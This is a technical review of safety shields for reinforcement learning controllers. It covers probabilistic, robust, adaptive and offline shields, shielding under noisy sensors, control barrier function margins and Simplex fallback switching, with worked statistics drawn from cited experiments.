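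Könighofer and colleagues count only violations within a limited number of steps. Without a limit, the probability of a violation often reaches 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model accumulate. However, a shield with a short lookahead may let the agent enter a state where every action is dangerous.

Computing the risks for all states in advance is feasible only for small models, so their shield computes risks while the machine runs. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each route from the next junction. The computation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the agent must be able to wait. The method therefore suits route planning better than throttle control, which needs a new command every few milliseconds.

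### Small risks add up even when the model is right

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 5%, an agent that takes 20 actions at that limit has a 64% chance of at least one violation. The shield calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will act carefully from then on, and repeats this assumption at the next step.

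*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this effect can be when the shield has a perfect model. One task was to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. An agent trained only for reward violated the safety requirement with probability 0.479, against a limit of 0.01. A shield that allowed actions within a fixed margin of the lowest risk blocked nothing, so the probability stayed at 0.479. Presumably no single choice added enough risk to exceed the margin.

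They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that always causes a crash, and the limit is 50%. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that crashes in both does not. When the agent chooses the crashing action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one, so it must either block a policy that meets the limit or risk allowing one that doesn't.

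Heck and colleagues solve this by choosing which policies to allow. Their shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds choices the agent has tried to make, one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. On the battery task, this shield reduced the probability of a violation to 0.010. It allowed 79% of the agent's choices, barely more than the 77% allowed by a shield that permitted no avoidable risk. In a slippery corridor with a limit of 0.1, the share of choices allowed rose more, from 2% to 20%.

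The shield can learn from the agent's attempts during operation, but it must wait until the end of an episode before it changes its rules. Suppose a coin flip sends a robot to the left or right room, and the robot could crash in either. If the shield changed its rules immediately, it could allow the crash in whichever room the robot entered. Each change would look safe on its own, but the robot would always crash.

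### Three crashes in a hundred trials

The battery shield used exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a violation must never happen, knowing which transitions are possible is enough to build the shield. If the requirement only forbids certain states, the model may also include transitions that don't exist, which makes the shield stricter than necessary. But a missing transition can invalidate the guarantee.

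If the requirement allows some risk, the probabilities matter too. Suppose an action caused 3 crashes in 100 trials and the highest crash probability allowed is 0.05. A shield that uses the estimate of 0.03 allows the action. A more careful shield could use the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which is the crash rate at which 3 or fewer crashes in 100 trials would have a probability of 5%. This bound is about 0.076, so the second shield blocks the action.

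If the true crash rate is 0.08, only the second shield is right. If the true rate is 0.03, the second shield blocks an acceptable action. With 100 trials, the first shield allows an action after up to 5 crashes and the second after at most 1. The probability that each shield allows the action is therefore:

| True crash rate | Shield using the estimate | Shield using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
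| 0.03 (acceptable) | 92% | 19% |
| 0.08 (too high) | 18% | 0.2% |

Using the upper bound almost eliminates the dangerous error but makes the harmless one common. More trials make it rarer. After 12 crashes in 400 trials, the estimate is still 0.03, but the bound falls to about 0.048, so the second shield allows the action.

A complete model contains many uncertain probabilities, and a guarantee for the whole model requires the bounds on all of them to hold at once. With 1,000 bounds and an overall confidence of 95%, each bound may fail with a probability of only 0.00005. For 3 crashes in 100 trials, the upper bound on the crash probability then rises to about 0.16.

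Confidence bounds cover only the error that comes from having few trials. If the brakes wear out after the trials, the bound still describes the old brakes, however many trials there were. The bound also doesn't account for a simulator with the wrong physics, such as the one in the SAILR experiment, which used half the robot's mass.

### Planning for the worst model that fits the data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a whole model. The method replaces each unknown probability with an interval, then computes an action's risk using the most harmful combination of probabilities that the intervals allow. If every interval contains the true probability, the shield's limit also holds on the real system.

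Their shield limits the total risk by giving the agent a *violation budget*. The agent decides in advance what budget each possible next state will receive. Suppose the agent's budget is 0.05 and an action leads to open floor with probability 0.9 and to a narrow aisle with probability 0.1. The agent can assign 0.02 to the open floor and 0.32 to the aisle, because 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05. If the data allow a probability of up to 0.15 for the aisle, the total could reach 0.065, so the shield rejects the plan. The agent could stay within its budget by lowering the aisle's to 0.22.

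Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield blocks no policy that would be safe under every model in the intervals, if the risk calculation is exact. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the two shields receive different information. In the coin-toss example, the agent must commit its whole budget to one of the rooms before the toss, so the shield no longer needs information about what would have happened in the other room.

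A transition that never appears in the data may still be possible. After 100 trials without a crash, for example, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the crash rate is still about 0.03. The shield therefore needs either a list of all possible transitions or a known minimum probability for every possible transition. With such a minimum, enough samples can rule out a missed transition.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. They compared it with a shield that knew the true model and one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and set the overall confidence at 95%. The shield that treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when the number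 of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met that level wherever they could build one, and its rewards approached those of the true-model shield as the samples increased. On some tasks, too few samples made the confidence intervals so wide that no policy could meet the required level.

Each safety measurement used 15 episodes and three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 6.4%. The tests can therefore show that a shield fails often, but the evidence that the robust shield stays within its exact limit comes from the proof.

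The samples also came from a simulator that could start in any state and try any action. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, a model with 1,000 pairs needs 20 million samples. Few real machines could supply that many. The guarantee for a shield built from simulated samples applies to the simulator.

### Updating the shield during training

Without a simulator, the data have to come from the machine itself. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the learner collect them while it trains. Their software has the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts how often each transition occurs and, by default, recomputes the probability intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows actions whose risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies,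 it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

A robust shield has trouble learning this way because it blocks actions with little data along with dangerous ones, so the missing data are never collected. Similarly, IBRL collects no new evidence about actions its critic has wrongly rejected. One alternative is an *optimistic* shield, which uses the most favourable values in the intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it.

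By default, Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield but let the learner ignore it on the 5% of steps where it explores at random. Without this exception, the learner missed better routes on two of the five tasks. But the exception also leaves the machine unprotected during training for an average of five steps in a 100-step episode, when the learner may take any action.

In the gravity task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Averaged over 100 training runs, the final policy without a shield earned 30.35 but violated the requirement in 99.2% of episodes. A shield with the true model reduced violations to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. With the adaptive shield, which starts without the probabilities, the violation rate was about the same, at 4%, but the reward was only 8.27.

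The lookahead had a large effect on two of the tasks. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Lookahead (steps) | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
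| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield at the crossroads let the agent take the dangerous road every time it mattered, and the 5% threshold made no difference. An engineer should therefore base the lookahead on the longest delay between a bad decision and its consequences. The gravity rewards suggest that a longer lookahead only makes the shield stricter.

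On a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the final policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The shield rarely found an action it could certify, so it mostly used its rule for choosing among the least dangerous ones. An operator who logged how often this happens could see when the stated limit does not apply.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. When Brorholt and colleagues recomputed the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, unsafe episodes on the gravity task fell from 8.2% to 0%, but the reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. On the aircraft task, unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9%. Each update changes which actions the learner may take, so a policy that suited the old shield may work badly under the new one.

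### Using an old controller's records

A plant that has run under the same controller for years may have enough data to build a shield before any learning starts. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy entirely from such data. They assume that engineers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and they estimate the transition probabilities as intervals.

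One method that Galesloot and colleagues build on, SPIBB, improves the old controller only where data are plentiful. For any action that appears too rarely in a given state, the new policy keeps the old controller's probability of taking it. This protects performance if the old controller is good, but it also preserves the old controller's dangerous behavior. They therefore apply the shield to the old controller first. If the old controller gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the third, they split its 0.2 equally between the other two, giving 0.6 and 0.4.

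The method was tested on four small tasks, with each experiment repeated 1,000 times. With little data, the shielded policies generally performed better than the unshielded ones, and with plenty of data the two were about equal. The largest difference was on a Pacman task with 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded method produced policies from small datasets that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

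Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by average return rather than by counting violations. Only unsafe states gave negative rewards, so they took a negative average return as a sign that a policy could reach one. But a policy with a positive average return may still sometimes reach unsafe states, so the results are stronger evidence that returns improved than that violations fell.

The good results with little data probably owe little to the statistical guarantee. The method estimates each transition probability with a margin of

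η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N)

where N is the number of times the action appears in that state and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. With 1,000 uncertain transitions and the overall confidence of 90% that they used, the margin after 10 observations is 0.70. It takes about 124 observations to bring it down to 0.20. With smaller samples, the shield often can't certify any action near a hazard and has to allow the one that looks least dangerous. Knowing where the hazards are and which moves could lead there may already be enough to make that a good choice.

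The old controllers in these tests also chose half their actions at random on three tasks and 95% on the fourth, so their records contained a variety of actions in each state. A PID controller issues one command for each combination of measurement and internal state, so its records contain little evidence about any other command. A shield built from those records would have to block most alternatives, leaving the learner little room to improve. Small, deliberate variations in the controller's commands would make the records more useful, if the plant can tolerate them.

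### Removing the shield after training

An operator may want to remove the shield after training because it slows the controller down or blocks too many good actions. Könighofer and colleagues tested the effect of removing it on their Snake players. The shield improved performance during training in every case, but in most experiments, policies trained with the shield behaved less safely after its removal than policies trained without one.

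Lack of feedback is a likely cause. As with the hot-water tank, a shielded agent may never learn that a blocked action is a mistake, while an unshielded one learns it by crashing. Suppose every permitted action in some state has a value of −1 because each step carries a time penalty, while the blocked action still has its initial value of 0. When the shield is removed, the agent chooses the previously blocked action.

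Könighofer and colleagues tried to correct this with *informed shields*, which give the agent a negative reward for every action they block. The final policies were still less safe in most experiments. This may be because a shielded agent can spend much of its training close to danger. A small error in its value estimates does no harm while the shield is on, but can cause a crash once it is removed. An agent that trains without a shield experiences such crashes during training and may learn to keep its distance.

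Carr and colleagues report a more favourable result when they gradually disabled the shield. Their agents acted on incomplete observations and rarely received rewards. According to the paper, the agents learned to mimic the shield, stayed safe without it and kept most of the performance they had gained from it. Unlike a penalty, gradual removal lets the agent experience the consequences of its own mistakes while the shield still prevents many of them.

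This could explain why the two papers reached different conclusions, but their tasks and learning algorithms also differed. A direct test would train the same agent on one task with abrupt removal, gradual removal and penalties for blocked actions, and count the violations after each.

Carr and colleagues also found that trained agents without a shield still sometimes acted unsafely. They suggest removing the shield when it is too cautious and entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate rather than dangerous. Gradual removal exposes the machine to some of the violations that the shield was meant to prevent, so it should be done in a simulator. The shield should stay in place if a violation could injure someone.

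## Making a shield work with noisy observations

A shield built from a perfect model can still allow a safety violation if it reads a faulty sensor. The model gives the safe actions for every state, but at run time the shield looks up the state the sensor reports, which may not be the machine's actual state.

The hot-water tank's valve stays open for at least three seconds, so it may not open when the tank contains more than 93 litres. If the tank contains 95 litres but the gauge reads 92, the shield lets the agent open the valve, and the tank can be full after two and a half seconds, while the valve is still locked open.

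If only the learned controller reads the noisy gauge, it proposes worse actions, but a shield with an accurate gauge blocks the dangerous ones. The noise then reduces performance and causes more interventions. If both read the noisy gauge, one error can make the controller propose a dangerous action and also prevent the shield from detecting the danger.

If the gauge is never wrong by more than 3 litres, the shield can allow for the error by tightening both of its limits by 3 litres. A reading of 92 could mean any level from 89 to 95, so the shield should let the valve open only at readings up to 90 instead of 93. It should also force the valve open at readings below 7 instead of 4. The agent can then act freely over 83 litres of the gauge's range instead of 89.

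A gauge error of 45 litres would leave no safe choice at some readings. At a reading of 48.5 litres, the tank might hold 3.5 litres, in which case the valve must open, or 93.5 litres, in which case it must stay shut. Every remedy for a noisy shield risks blocking every action in this way. The remedies differ in which possible states they guard against.

### Guarding against every possible state

Carr and colleagues' shield keeps a list of every state the machine could be in, given its past actions and observations. After each action, the shield replaces the list with every state the action could lead to from any state on it. After the next observation, it removes the states that could not have produced that observation. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the machine observes next, some policy is certain to avoid a violation from every state left on the list.

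This is stricter than checking that each state on the list is safe by itself. Suppose two states each have a safe way out, but one requires turning left and the other turning right. A machine that cannot tell the two states apart has no action that is safe in both, so the shield must keep it out of that situation.

The shield needs only the possible transitions and the observations that each state can produce, not the probabilities of either. This makes it attractive when nobody has measured how often a sensor fails.

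Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks, with 5,000 training episodes per task. Without a shield, the learner averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. With the shield there were none. They also gave the learner the list of possible states as an extra input, without blocking any actions. The learner improved faster but still acted unsafely, because the list shows where the machine may be, but not which actions are unsafe. Abruptly removing the shield led to 502 violations after training, compared with 5 for gradual removal.

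An agent can sometimes act to shorten the list of possible states. In one task, it must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. It sees only nearby cells but can spend a step scanning the whole grid. At one point, the shield blocked moves south and east because of where the robot might be, so the agent scanned instead. On a real machine, taking a second reading could serve the same purpose.

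The method's weakness is that a state with a probability of one in ten thousand restricts the agent as much as a likely one. If a camera very occasionally mistakes the far left of a road for the far right, both positions may stay on the list of possible states, and they require opposite corrections.

### Sets that probably contain the true state

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the unlikely states. The task is to keep an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway using a camera. A neural network assigns each image to one of 15 states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings.

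Their method, *conformal prediction*, turns the network's single answer into a set of answers. The software runs the trained network on new images whose true states are known and records the score the network gives the true state in each. It then picks a cut-off that the true state passes in a chosen share of the images, say 99%, with a small correction for the number of images. At run time, the set contains every state whose score passes the cut-off. The set may contain one state for a clear image and several for a blurred one. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

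The chosen share is called the *coverage*. It carries over to new images only if they are *exchangeable* with the calibration images, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of situations. A controller can break this assumption by steering the machine into a different mix. Suppose the set contains the true state 99.9% of the time near the centreline but only 90% of the time near the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, the overall coverage is 98.9%. If a controller spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to about 95%, and the extra errors occur near the edge, where they are most dangerous.

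Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random on the taxiway, so a controller that follows the centreline will receive a different mix of images. They suggest collecting new calibration images from runs of the shielded system and repeating the process. They leave a proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work.

### From 99% per step to 82% per run

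Coverage applies to a single image, but a run needs every set to contain the true state. With 99% coverage at each of 20 steps and independent errors, the probability that all 20 sets are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Camera errors are rarely independent, since glare or a dirty lens can affect many images in a row. However the errors are related, a 1% chance of a miss at each step means the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps is at most 20%, so all the sets are right in at least 80% of runs. If the misses cluster in a few bad runs, the share of runs in which all the sets are right can be as high as 99%.

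| Coverage per step | All 20 sets right, if errors are independent | All 20 sets right, in any case |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | no guarantee |
| 99% | 82% | at least 80% |
| 99.5% | 90% | at least 90% |
| 99.75% | 95% | at least 95% |

An engineer who wants 95% coverage for the whole run therefore needs 99.75% at each step. A miss does not always cause a violation, because the action the shield allows may still be safe in the true state. The calculation also assumes that the stated coverage holds at every step, which again depends on exchangeability.

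### Sets that leave no action

Higher coverage requires larger sets, which leave fewer actions. Suppose the only safe action is to steer right at the left edge of the taxiway and left at the right edge, while all actions are safe on the centreline. If the set contains the left edge and the centreline, the shield still allows steering right. If it contains both edges, the shield allows nothing, because no action is safe at both, and the run is *stuck*.

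Scarbro and colleagues measured this effect in a simulator, using a small wheeled robot instead of the aircraft. They used 5,500 camera images, 15% of them for calibration, and coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. The underlying shield blocked any action whose risk of leaving the safe region within five steps exceeded a limit, which they set at 10%, 20% or 30%. They then built a probabilistic model of the whole system and computed the robot's chances of failing, getting stuck or finishing in runs of up to 30 steps.

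Raising the coverage lowered the chance of failure and raised the chance of getting stuck. At 95% coverage, the conformal shield was more likely to finish than an ordinary shield that used the network's single prediction. At higher coverage levels it was less likely to finish, because it got stuck so often. The ordinary shield could never get stuck, since each state on its own had at least one allowed action. The conformal shield therefore got stuck only because its sets combined states that needed different actions.

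The conformal shield also does not use past observations. If the aircraft was at the left edge a moment ago, it cannot be at the right edge now, however ambiguous the new image is. The shield could therefore remove from each set the states that are unreachable from the previous set. Smaller sets would allow more actions, but one error could then cause others, because if a set excludes the true state, the next set may exclude it too.

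### Weighing the possible states

A *belief* assigns a probability to each possible state, based on the history so far. After each action and observation, the software updates the belief with Bayes' rule. The update needs the probability of each observation in each true state, which engineers have to estimate from data.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, allow for errors in those estimates. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a system whose state the controller cannot observe directly.) They count how often the perception network produces each output in each true state and put a confidence interval around every resulting probability. The shield allows an action only if the action is safe with a probability of at least β under every belief compatible with the intervals.

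Their two-state example shows the calculation. Suppose the aircraft is either left or right of the centreline, and the belief in "left" lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera now reports "left". It does so with a probability w₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 when the aircraft is on the left, and w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 when it is on the right. If b is the old belief in "left", the new one is

b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂).

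The value is lowest, at 0.28/0.52 = 0.54, when b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4. It is highest, at 0.87, when b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2. If steering right is safe only on the left side, its guaranteed probability of being safe is 0.54, so a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the middle of every range would compute 0.73 and allow it.

With many states and steps, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, and update the bounds by solving a series of linear optimisation problems. The result, which they call an envelope, contains every possible belief and some impossible ones. Because of these extra beliefs, the shield can block a safe action, but it never allows an action that the exact calculation would block.

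The intervals describe the camera's output in a given state, which does not depend on how often the controller visits that state. The method therefore avoids the main weakness of the conformal shield. It is still vulnerable to changes in the camera's output within a state. Rain, for example, may push the true probabilities outside their intervals, and collecting more images in dry weather makes this more likely because it narrows the intervals.

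The belief update also assumes that errors at successive steps are independent given the true state. Suppose glare makes the camera report "left" three times in a row. With the middle values of 0.8 and 0.3, each report multiplies the odds of "left" by 2.7, so a belief of 0.50 rises to 0.95. If all three reports come from the same patch of glare, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the belief should be 0.73. The intervals don't prevent this overcounting, since even with their most cautious values, three reports raise a belief of 0.50 to 0.84.

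The safety guarantee weakens with the length of the run, as coverage does. If each allowed action is safe with probability β, and a safe action keeps the machine in the safe region with probability γ, the machine stays there for H steps with a probability of at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

The guarantee holds with the confidence chosen for the whole set of intervals. In the taxiing model γ is 1, so β = 0.95 gives a guarantee of only 36% over 20 steps. A 95% guarantee would need β = 0.9974.

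### The taxiing tests

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on an aircraft taxiing task, using real data on how often a perception network confuses one state with another. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed each action, and if the shield blocked it, the software picked an allowed action at random. Each run lasted up to 20 steps and ended early if the aircraft left the safe region or the shield blocked every action.

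The tests used two kinds of perception error. In the *uniform* condition, each run drew its observation probabilities at random from the intervals. In the *adversarial* condition, a search looked for the probabilities within the intervals that caused the most failures, and every run used those. The table gives each shield's results from 200 runs at the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Shield | Uniform: failed | Stuck | Finished | Adversarial: failed | Stuck | Finished |
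|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Single belief, no intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Every possible state | 9% | 91% | 0% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0% |

The last row shows the shield of Carr and colleagues. On this task it could not rule out a violation from any starting point, so its guarantee did not apply and it blocked almost everything. The shield that used only the latest observation did no better. Both have low failure rates mainly because their runs stopped early, leaving little time for a failure to occur.

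The interval shield's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than the single-belief shield's in both conditions. If the two shields were equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in the uniform condition, without correcting for having chosen the best of nine thresholds for each shield. The added safety also involved a trade-off. With β lowered from 0.95 to 0.90, the single-belief shield still failed in 36% of uniform runs, but it got stuck in only 1% and finished 63%.

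A second experiment on the same task varied the width of the intervals and found a smaller advantage for the interval shield. In the adversarial condition, its best failure rate was 27%, with 53.5% of runs finished. The single-belief shield failed in 29.5% of runs and finished 70%. The 2.5-point difference in failure rate is well within the sampling error, so an operator would need a strong reason to accept that many fewer completed runs.

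The adversarial condition is also milder than its name suggests, because the search tested each candidate set of probabilities on only five runs, too few to find the worst case reliably. At β = 0.85, the interval shield failed more often in the uniform condition (43.5%) than in the adversarial one (35%). Choosing replacement actions at random probably adds failures too, since an allowed action can still be a poor one. Choosing the action most likely to be safe would be an easy improvement to test. The comparison does not include the same controller without a shield, so it cannot show how many failures any of these shields prevented.

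Results on other tasks depended on how much each observation revealed. On a pole-balancing task, where one observation nearly identifies the state, every shield that could run had a failure rate of 3% or less and never got stuck. On a grid task with 50 states and only three different observations, the interval shield had a failure rate of 5.5%, compared with 16% when using a single belief, but it got stuck in 80.5% of runs.

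Computing time also limits the method. On the taxiing task, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision, while the single-belief shield took about 0.01 milliseconds. On a task with 344 states, the interval calculation was too slow to use.

### Interval and conformal shields on the same camera data

Scarbro and Mangal repeated the taxiing test with the simulated camera data from the conformal study to compare the two approaches. These failure rates therefore cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

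| Shield | Setting | Uniform: failed | Stuck | Finished | Adversarial: failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% | 15.5% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Conformal | 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Interval envelope | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Single belief | β = 0.95 (uniform), 0.90 (adversarial) | 47% | 15% | 38% | 56% | 3% | 41% |

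At 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield has the lowest failure rate in the table, but it got stuck in 85.5% of its uniform runs, and six in seven of the rest failed. At 95% coverage, it never got stuck but failed in three quarters of runs. This fits the earlier calculation that all 20 sets contain the true state in only 36% of runs at that level. The interval shield falls between these extremes, and the single-belief shield finished the most runs in both conditions.

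None of these shields is fit for use on an aircraft. Their failure rates are still useful for comparison, but they are less precise than they look. According to the paper, each result comes from 200 runs, but the confidence intervals for the interval and single-belief shields are consistent with about 100 runs.

The comparison also doesn't test the main argument for intervals, which is that they should have an advantage when the controller visits a different mix of states from the one in the calibration data. Scarbro and Mangal assumed that the mix stays the same. A better test would be to calibrate both shields on images from one controller and then run them with another.

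### Adding a margin to a barrier function

All these shields use a finite list of states. For a machine with continuous positions and speeds, engineers often use a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The shield limits how fast h can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as the machine reaches the boundary.

A robot drives towards a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = d − 0.5. A simple rule limits its speed in metres per second to the value of h. At 2.5 metres the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it must stop. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the robot stops only 0.2 metres from the wall.

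Subtracting a margin of 0.3 from the speed limit fixes this, and the robot then stops at exactly 0.5 metres. But the same margin makes it stop at 0.8 metres with an accurate sensor, and at 1.1 metres with a sensor that underestimates the distance by 0.3 metres. If the robot has to get within a metre of the wall to do its job, stopping at 1.1 metres is also a failure.

In general, the command u has to satisfy

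a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ ρ

where b measures how strongly the command changes h, and a combines the change in h without any command with the rate of decrease that the rule permits. The margin ρ is zero in the ordinary version. When the controller's proposal breaks the rule, the shield picks the closest command that satisfies it. With a noisy sensor, the software has to evaluate a and b at the estimated state, and the margin has to make up for the difference.

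Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use a margin that depends only on b:

ρ = γ₁·|b| + γ₂·|b|²

An earlier method, the measurement-robust barrier function, calculated its margin from a known limit on the sensor error, but for large errors there may be no valid function of that kind. The newer margin can be added to any ordinary barrier function if the commands have no limits. Real actuators have limits, so engineers have to check that the machine can carry out the stricter commands.

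The shield guarantees that the machine stays in the original safe region for sensor errors up to a certain size. For larger errors, up to a second limit, it guarantees that the machine stays in a somewhat larger region. Engineers can build the shield without knowing the size of the error, but they need to know the size to work out which guarantee applies.

The same margin protects against action bias. If the commands are offset by D, the original safe region remains safe as long as D is at most γ₁. If D is larger and the permitted rate of decrease equals h, then h can fall no lower than −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). With γ₁ = 0.1, γ₂ = 0.5 and D = 0.25, this limit is about −0.011, so the system can enter the unsafe region only very slightly.

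Larger margins do not always protect better against sensor errors. In simulation, Nanayakkara and colleagues drove a robot along a corridor and added errors that made its position look safer than it was. The ordinary barrier function failed with errors as small as 0.1, while suitable margins kept the robot inside the corridor. But with the margin parameters set to γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle instead of following its intended path. Very large margins can also reduce the error that the shield can tolerate, because the command then reacts sharply to tiny changes in the estimate, much as a high gain in a PID controller amplifies noise.

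### A learned margin on a walking robot

Instead of adding a margin, a shield can look for a command that is safe in every state the machine might be in. Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that this works badly when a robot has to pass an obstacle. If the robot might be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, no single turn suits both cases. The robot may then slow down or stop in front of it, like the conformal shield whose set contains both edges of the taxiway.

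Their first method uses the worst value of a over all states the sensor error permits, but takes b from the estimated state, so the shield can commit to one side. Only an error in b can then make the command unsafe, and the software can check afterwards whether the command leaves enough margin for that error. If it does, the command is safe for every possible state.

The second method replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which computes a margin from the estimated state and the limit on the estimation error. The network first learns to reproduce the first method's margins. It then trains on simulated drives, with penalties for unsafe states and for unnecessary changes to the controller's commands. This training can reduce margins that are larger than necessary, but the learned margins have no formal guarantee.

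Rober and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated quadrotor flying around an obstacle, with 1,000 flights at each noise level. At a noise level of 0.3, 17.7% of flights with the ordinary barrier function broke a safety limit. The margin of Nanayakkara and colleagues reduced this to 15.5% with both parameters at 0.2 and to 3.8% with both at 1. Neither of the new methods had any violations, and the quadrotor reached its goal almost as quickly as with the ordinary function. The learned margin took 0.57 milliseconds per step. A method that looked for one command that was safe in all possible states also had no violations, but it took 45 milliseconds per step and 2% of its flights ran out of time.

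In the hardware test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to walk past two obstacles. It estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. Rober and colleagues added a constant sideways error of 15 centimetres to the estimate. They ran ten trials with an ordinary barrier function and ten with the learned margin, from a matching range of starting positions. A motion-capture system recorded the robot's true path. They counted a collision if the robot's centre crossed the boundary of a zone around an obstacle.

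The robot with the ordinary function collided in three of its ten trials, and the robot with the learned margin in none. Ten trials are too few to establish a low collision rate, since a robot with a true rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of no collisions. The difference between the methods is also uncertain. If both had the same collision rate, there would be about an 11% chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary function. The recorded paths strengthen the result because they show that the collisions happened where position errors would be expected to cause them.

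Both errors in this test were systematic, so the result provides little evidence about random noise. Rober and colleagues had also measured the drift in earlier runs and set the error limit to cover both the drift and the sideways error they added. The test therefore shows that the learned margin can work when the limit is right. An engineer would also need to know what happens when drift makes the robot's estimate wrong by more than the limit, as can happen when its feet slide on a slippery floor.

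## Deciding when to hand control to a fallback policy

A shield can run out of safe actions. In the taxiing tests, the run ended when this happened, but a real machine keeps moving, so a fallback policy has to take over. Most of the design work is deciding when to switch.

### An unverified controller, a trusted one and a switch

The standard arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, in which an unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine and a monitor can switch to a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes the monitor as switching when it predicts a loss of safety. The advanced controller can be any neural network, because the safety argument depends only on the fallback and the monitor.

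The monitor has to predict, since a switch that waits for a violation comes too late. It must act while the state is still recoverable, and a braking car shows what that takes. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall at v = 10 m/s. The fallback brakes at a = 5 m/s², the brakes respond after t = 0.2 seconds, and the position estimate may be wrong by e = 1 metre. The fallback needs control at a measured distance of at least

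d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e = 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 metres.

At 20 m/s the same formula gives 45 metres, so a fixed handover distance won't work. The 13-metre figure holds only if the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, the distance rises to 14.3 metres. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another metre between checks.

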